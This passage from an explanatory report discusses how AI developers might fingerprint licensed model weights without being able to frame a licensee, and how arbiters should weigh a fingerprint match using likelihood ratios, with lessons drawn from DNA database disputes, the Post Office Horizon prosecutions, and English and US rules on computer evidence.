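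Marks embedded by further training, as in *DeepMarks*, don't fit buyer-seller watermarking protocols. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes other early methods that also add a term for the mark to the training objective.

Suppose the developer tried this with firm 17's encrypted mark. After one training step, the weights would depend on the mark, so they would be encrypted too. For the next step, the developer would have to run training examples through the network to see how L₀, the ordinary loss that preserves the model's performance, changes. This requires multiplying encrypted weights from one layer by encrypted results from the layer before, which Paillier encryption can't do. The term for the mark in *DeepMarks* could still be computed, because it needs only sums and multiplication by known numbers.

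Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, so it could in principle handle the training. Bianchi and Piva considered it very computationally demanding in 2013. Even if it has become much faster, the developer would still have to run every training step under encryption, separately for each recipient.

A developer might avoid this by training the parts of the mark in advance. In the system by Liu and his co-authors that builds a copy from ready-made packages, each copy is the base model plus 16 of 64 packages of weight changes. With a secret bit for each package, this becomes

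copy = base model + b₁ × package 1 + … + b₆₄ × package 64

The developer knows the base model and the packages, so it could calculate the copy from encrypted bits. But it would have to encrypt every weight that any package changes, which could be a large part of the model. The 4.3 billion possible fingerprints also give weaker protection than a 128-bit secret, especially if the arbiter accepts near matches. Liu and his co-authors did not design their system for this purpose, and it would need testing.

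A mark that is simply added to the weights can damage the model, because the model can't adapt to it during training as it can in ordinary fingerprinting. The developer also can't test firm 17's finished copy before sending it, though it can add random marks of the same strength to test copies and measure the damage. Deng and colleagues warn that inserting two marks, one for looking up the sale and one for proving guilt, degrades the model further, so they combine the two into one.

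### Other ways to make a private copy

Other methods can hide the finished copy from the developer without Paillier encryption, and some of them can handle trained marks.

| Method | Can it make trained marks? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | In principle | Too much computation and communication for a large model |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Firm 17 has to trust the chip and the code |
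| Third-party marking service | Yes | The service can help the developer frame firm 17 |
| Reordering the weights | No training needed | Hiding the order from the developer is expensive |

Secure multiparty computation lets the developer and firm 17 compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The developer would supply the model, the firm would supply its secret, and only the firm would receive the marked copy. Choi and colleagues dismissed an earlier fingerprinting scheme based on this approach as impractical because of its complexity. Marking a large model by training would be harder still, since the two sides would have to carry out every training step on billions of hidden weights.

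Trusted hardware avoids most of this slowdown because the processor decrypts the model internally and trains it at close to normal speed. The processor could receive firm 17's secret directly, so the developer's staff would never handle it. Hardware is therefore the most practical choice for watermarks embedded by training, if firm 17 accepts the risks of physical attacks and faulty code.

A marking service can also train a mark in the ordinary way. *NWaaS* (2025) proposes such a service for model owners who lack computing power. The owner can keep the sensitive parts of the model, or all of it, on its own machines while the service helps with the training. The design assumes that the service follows the procedure but may try to learn about the model. It protects the owner's model from such a service, but it doesn't protect firm 17 from a service that helps the owner.

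A developer can mark a model without training it by reordering its weights. In many layers of a language model, the internal units can be reordered without changing the model's answers, as long as the connected weights are rearranged to match. Luan, Wei and colleagues use this order as a mark in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*. They convert an identifier, such as a customer's name and a date, into a series of reorderings, with extra information to correct errors. Llama-3.2-1B has room for up to 33 reorderings. The tracer reads the mark by comparing the leaked weights with the original model.

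This takes few resources and hardly affects the model, but the developer chooses the order and could make an identical copy at any time. Luan and colleagues test whether users can forge a mark, but they assume the provider is honest.

Firm 17 could hide the order from the developer by supplying it as a table of encrypted 0s and 1s. Each weight in the new copy would then be a sum over every weight that might move into its place, which would take 8,192 encrypted multiplications per weight in a layer with 8,192 units. If the firm instead reordered its own copy after delivery, the developer could not be sure the mark was there. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* makes the same objection to letting participants mark their own copies, since a leaker can skip the step, weaken the mark or embed a false one.

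### Protocols for neural networks

Searches of a large archive of research preprints found no buyer-seller protocol designed for neural networks from 2026 or earlier, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Some recent systems are similar but do not protect recipients from the developer.

The closest in purpose is ZK-Trace, but its tracer knows every recipient's fingerprint and can embed it again in another copy.

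Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-Seller Environment*, address theft by training an image classifier to work only when the user adds a faint pattern, derived from a secret key, to each image. Their classifiers were about 90–94% accurate with the right pattern and 12% or less without it. The seller generates the key and sends it to the buyer, so a leaked key would not show which of them had released it.

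*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* attaches a signature-checking circuit to a model. The model gives a special answer only if the input carries a valid digital signature, which can't be forged without the signing key. If only the recipient held that key, only the recipient could trigger the answer. But the developer would need the matching public key to build the circuit, and could attach the same circuit to another copy of the model.

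A developer that wanted a buyer-seller protocol today would have to adapt one designed for images. The encryption would be computationally practical for a few thousand weights. It is unclear whether a mark added without training would survive fine-tuning and merging, and how much it would degrade a large language model's performance.

### After the developer has read the mark

These protocols keep firm 17's mark secret from the developer only until the developer obtains the firm's copy. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a seller with a leaked copy can subtract its own mark and recover the buyer's. The developer can then make as many copies with firm 17's mark as it likes.

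Binding the mark to one sale prevents the developer from using it to support an accusation about another product, but not a second accusation about the same product. Suppose an employee of firm 17 sells the model to a competitor in April, and the developer obtains that copy and wins damages from the firm. In June the model appears on a public website with the same mark. The mark can't show whether it came from the competitor, a second leak at firm 17, or the developer, which has had a copy with that mark since April.

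If the developer gives firm 17 a newly marked copy after the April case and the arbiter stops accepting the old mark as evidence, the firm is protected from repeated accusations. However, the developer could no longer use the old mark to prove that the firm was responsible for the June release. If firm 17 still had its old copy, it could post the model publicly with little risk. The developer could discourage this by requiring the firm to delete the old copy before receiving the new one, but it could not be sure that the firm had kept no backup.

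## How strongly a match counts against a recipient

A developer that finds a match still has to persuade an arbiter that it is evidence against the recipient. In the earlier 64-bit example, the developer's expert might testify that an innocent firm's fingerprint would match the leaked copy this well only once in 540 cases. The chance that firm 17 is innocent could be far higher than 1 in 540, but the arbiter might conclude from the testimony that it is 1 in 540.

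### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The expert's figure is the chance of a match if firm 17's copy was not the source. The arbiter needs the chance that the copy was not the source, given that it matched. That also depends on how likely the copy was to be the source before anyone read the mark.

Suppose that each of 200 firms is equally likely to be the source of a leak, and the tracer tests only firm 17's fingerprint. Over 20,000 leaks, firm 17 would be the source of about 100. It would match in 99 of those, because this test misses the source once in 90 cases. It would also match by chance in about 37 of the other 19,900. So 37 of the 136 matches, or 27%, would be false. Mistaking the chance that an innocent firm matches for the chance that a matching firm is innocent is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Here it would make the risk of a mistake look almost 150 times smaller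 than it is.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer more directly:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a match if firm 17's copy was the source, divided by the chance of a match if it wasn't. Here it is 89/90 divided by 1/540, or 534. The odds before the match, called the prior odds, were 1 to 199. Multiplying them by 534 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 that firm 17's copy was the source, or a probability of 73%.

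A better fingerprint can outweigh low prior odds. With the 128-bit fingerprints described earlier, an innocent firm matches once in 156 million cases, and the chance that firm 17's match is false drops below 1 in 500,000.

### The dispute over DNA databases

A tracer usually compares the leaked copy with every fingerprint in the registry. In the 1990s, after police began searching DNA databases for suspects, statisticians disagreed about how such a search affects the evidence. The US National Research Council (1996), in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, recommended multiplying the chance of a coincidental match by the number of profiles searched, because searching more profiles makes a coincidental match more likely. That year, David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that a search makes the case against the matching person slightly stronger, because it also rules out everyone else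 in the database.

The Council's multiplication is right for a developer deciding where to set its threshold. For 200 firms, it gives the 37% limit calculated earlier. Balding and Donnelly's argument applies when an arbiter weighs a particular match and knows the tracer compared every recipient.

Suppose firm 17 is the only firm that reaches the threshold, and one of the 200 copies must be the source. If firm 17's copy isn't the source, the test must have missed the real source, which has a 1 in 90 chance, and firm 17 must have matched by luck, which has a 1 in 540 chance. Even with 199 other possible sources, the chance that firm 17's match is false is only about 0.4%, compared with 27% when the tracer tested firm 17 alone.

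This reassuring result depends on the source being on the list. The leaked weights might instead come from the developer's unmarked base model, an unregistered internal test copy, or an unrelated model, and ruling out the other 199 firms does not rule out those sources.

| Assumed chance that the source is not on the list | Chance that firm 17's match is false |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2% |
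| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% |

The two approaches to DNA evidence agree if the arbiter applies them consistently. The Council's figure measures the evidence that the source is somewhere on the list. Before the search, the source was 200 times as likely to be somewhere on the list as to be firm 17, so the two factors of 200 cancel out. An arbiter who multiplies the error rate by 200 and also starts from a 1 in 200 chance for firm 17 adjusts for the number of firms twice.

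### What a perfect match leaves open

The calculation so far concerns only which copy leaked. Suppose that before anyone reads the mark, an arbiter thinks there is a 1% chance that firm 17 deliberately released its copy, a 2% chance that someone stole it from the firm, and a 1% chance that the leak came from the developer's duplicate of that copy. The remaining 96% covers every other source. These figures are assumed for illustration.

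If the detector never misses a genuine match, all three explanations predict the same result. With a false-match rate of p, the chance of deliberate release after the match is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.96p)

| False-match rate | Deliberate release | Theft from firm 17 | Developer's duplicate | False match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20.2% | 40.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| 1 in 540 | 23.9% | 47.9% | 23.9% | 4.3% |
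| 1 in 156 million | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | almost 0 |

Reducing the false match rate from 1 in 540 to 1 in 156 million raises the chance of deliberate release by about one percentage point. Even a perfect detector can't raise it above 25%, because a match is equally likely whether firm 17 published the file or a thief did (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't change the relative odds of those two explanations.

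Civil courts in England and the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures, the developer would fail to prove deliberate release. But if firm 17's contract made it liable for any escape of the weights from its custody, the developer could count both deliberate release and theft, and their combined probability of 75% would be enough. If a working asymmetric protocol had left the developer with no duplicate, the weights would almost certainly have escaped from firm 17's custody, but the chance of deliberate release would rise only to 33%.

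The two sides would probably argue about the starting figures. If the arbiter put the chance of theft at only 0.2% and the chance of a leaked duplicate at 0.1%, the same perfect match would imply a 77% chance of deliberate release. Few leaks of restricted weights are public, so there is little data to settle the argument. An expert can avoid taking sides by reporting the likelihood ratio for each pair of explanations and leaving the prior odds to the arbiter.

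### Evidence that separates the explanations

Access logs and breach reports can change the result much more than a better detector can, because theft, deliberate release and a leaked duplicate tend to leave different traces. The table starts from a perfect match and the original probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1%. The middle columns show the assumed probability of finding each piece of evidence under each explanation.

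| Additional evidence | If firm 17 released it | If a thief took it | If the duplicate leaked | Chance of deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 17 reported a break-in months before the leak | 2% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| An employee's account copied all the weights to a personal drive | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Someone copied firm 17's file from the developer's archive without explanation | 1% | 1% | 40% | 2% |
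| Firm 17's logs contain nothing unusual | 50% | 60% | 100% | 19% |

The early breach report is strong evidence of a break-in because few firms would file one otherwise. If the arbiter thought that a firm planning a leak would fake a report a quarter of the time, the chance of deliberate release would fall only to 20%. Clean logs change the probabilities little because they are fairly likely under all three explanations.

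An arbiter can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. A server log and a security report written from that log are effectively one piece of evidence.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Firm 17 may not be able to raise any of these explanations if the developer has all the relevant records. In similar circumstances, Britain's Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who run local branches, when its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

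A High Court case later proved that errors in Horizon had produced phantom losses, as Computer Weekly reports. The court also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions based on the system.

A real shortfall, a software error or a remote change could produce the same figure on a subpostmaster's screen, just as theft, deliberate release or a leaked duplicate can produce the same fingerprint. The subpostmasters needed error records and transaction data to tell what had caused the figure, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled these, and the Post Office failed to disclose important evidence about the system's faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that the subpostmasters lacked the computing and accounting skills to find the faults themselves,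 and that the judge at the trial of one of them, Seema Misra, did not recognise the injustice.

An AI company's licensee would probably have more technical expertise and money than a subpostmaster, but that expertise is of little use to firm 17 if it can't see the recovered mark, the registry's records or the developer's access logs.

### Computer evidence in English law

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the accused can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the other side has to prove that it worked. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's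 recommendation, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the Post Office convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody cited the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. Critics argue that it still reversed the burden of proof in practice. Removing the presumption would not stop a party from hiding evidence, but would give that party more reason to prepare evidence that its system worked.

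The presumption remains in force despite several attempts at reform. The ministry asked for evidence in 2025 and suggested that any new rule should cover output generated by software, including plagiarism detectors, but not text messages or photographs. A program that matches leaked weights to a recipient would seem to be covered. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and require courts to be satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their courts still function. The sponsors then withdrew the amendment.

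On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The draft concerned compliance with existing laws on hearsay and computer evidence. The committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that its members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. Many routine prosecutions, including those for driving offences, depend on computer evidence. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the hearsay rules.

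The ministry's review and the draft rules might not help firm 17, because they concern criminal trials and a developer would be more likely to sue for breach of contract or go to arbitration. The firm would be safer negotiating a licence that gives it the right to inspect the evidence.

### The proposed US rule

US federal courts regulate expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling an expert has to show that the testimony will help the court, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably. If the developer's tracer testified as an expert, these requirements would cover the tracing software too.

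These standards might not apply if the developer presented the program's output through an employee who had only run it. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap by applying the same standards to machine output offered without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) reports that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

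In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to recommend Rule 707 yet. It prepared a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain the system, and makes the party offering the evidence notify the other side. The committee it reports to also took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The judiciary's next proposals, published in August, did not include the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the advisory committee had scheduled a conference with technical experts and lawyers for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that even if the project continues, no version could take effect for more than three years.

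The new draft would let a court, in exceptional circumstances, rely on other proof instead of an expert, and some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. Such tests could measure how often a fingerprinting system produces false matches, but they would not establish whether someone stole firm 17's copy or leaked the developer's duplicate. Even if a tracing program met every requirement of the draft, the probability of deliberate release could therefore still be 25%.

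### What an accusation should disclose

The calculations above depend mostly on facts that only the developer knows. An arbiter can't check the calculations, and firm 17 can't challenge them, unless the developer discloses the following.

| Disclosure | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The error rate across all recipients and searches, and how the developer calculated it | The expert quoted 1 in 540 for a search with a 37% limit |
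| A dated record of the threshold, reading method and list of recipients | The developer chose the threshold after seeing the scores |
| Every test on the leaked model, including failures | Another test pointed away from firm 17 |
| Everyone who held a duplicate, the fingerprint or the means to recreate it, with access logs | Someone at the developer could have released the copy |
| The leaked files, the tracing program and the data needed to run it again | The program made an error, or the result depends on unreported settings |

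A test that finds no match can be evidence of innocence. Suppose the tracer finds a match in the weights with a likelihood ratio of 534, then tests the model's answers and finds none. If the second test would detect firm 17's copy 95% of the time and almost never match an innocent firm, the lack of a match has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. If the two tests make errors independently, the combined ratio is only 27. A developer that reported only the match would make its evidence look 20 times stronger than it was. Probable Futures, an academic research project, similarly argued in its response to the Ministry of Justice that prosecutors should acknowledge errors in probabilistic technology as important evidence for the defence.

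The access records help in estimating the chance that the developer's duplicate leaked. An earlier amendment by Lord Arbuthnot, also unsuccessful, listed matters that a court could consider when judging a computer system, including protection against unauthorised access, steps taken to fix errors, and independent audits. For a tracing system, the list would have to cover the archive of marked copies as well as the program that reads them.

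### Keeping the other fingerprints secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this. Anyone who learned another firm's fingerprint could plant it in a model, and colluders who learned the biases of a Tardos code could lower their scores. Disclosing the whole registry to defend firm 17 could put the other 199 firms at risk. Issuing new fingerprints afterwards would not fully remove that risk, because some firms might keep their old copies.

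Firm 17 can check most of the evidence without seeing the whole registry. If the developer committed to each fingerprint separately before the leak, it can open firm 17's commitment without revealing the other fingerprints. An examiner needs only the recovered mark to check the false-match rate for ordinary random fingerprints. The examiner can generate 100,000 new 64-bit fingerprints and count how many match the mark in at least 44 places, which should be about 185 if the developer's figure is right. For a Tardos code, the examiner would also need the biases, and a certificate like those in ZK-Trace would make the calculation easier to repeat.

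The examiner should be bound to secrecy, because even the recovered mark can be sensitive. If firm 17 is innocent and the copy came from firm 52, showing firm 17 the mark would reveal most of firm 52's fingerprint. The examiner should also be independent. An expert chosen only by the developer might share the developer's assumptions, so both sides should agree on the examiner, or the arbiter should appoint one. Firm 17's own expert, who would not see the secret data, could still propose tests for the examiner to run.

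The examiner could also test the tracer blind, by mixing the leaked model with 19 others that did not come from firm 17's copy and not saying which is which. This could expose a program that matches almost everything to firm 17, or a tracer who interprets unclear results to fit a suspicion. It could not confirm a very low error rate, because even if none of the 19 matched firm 17, the result would rule out only error rates above about 15%, with 95% confidence.

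These arrangements leave the developer little reason to refuse all inspection. If it refuses, the arbiter cannot verify the claimed error rate and may reasonably assume a worse one. If 200 firms are equally likely to be the source, only firm 17 is tested, and the assumed false-match rate is 1 in 100, a match would leave only about a one in three chance that firm 17's copy was the source. The developer could still use that match as a reason to ask firm 17 for its logs, but not as proof that the firm's copy had leaked.
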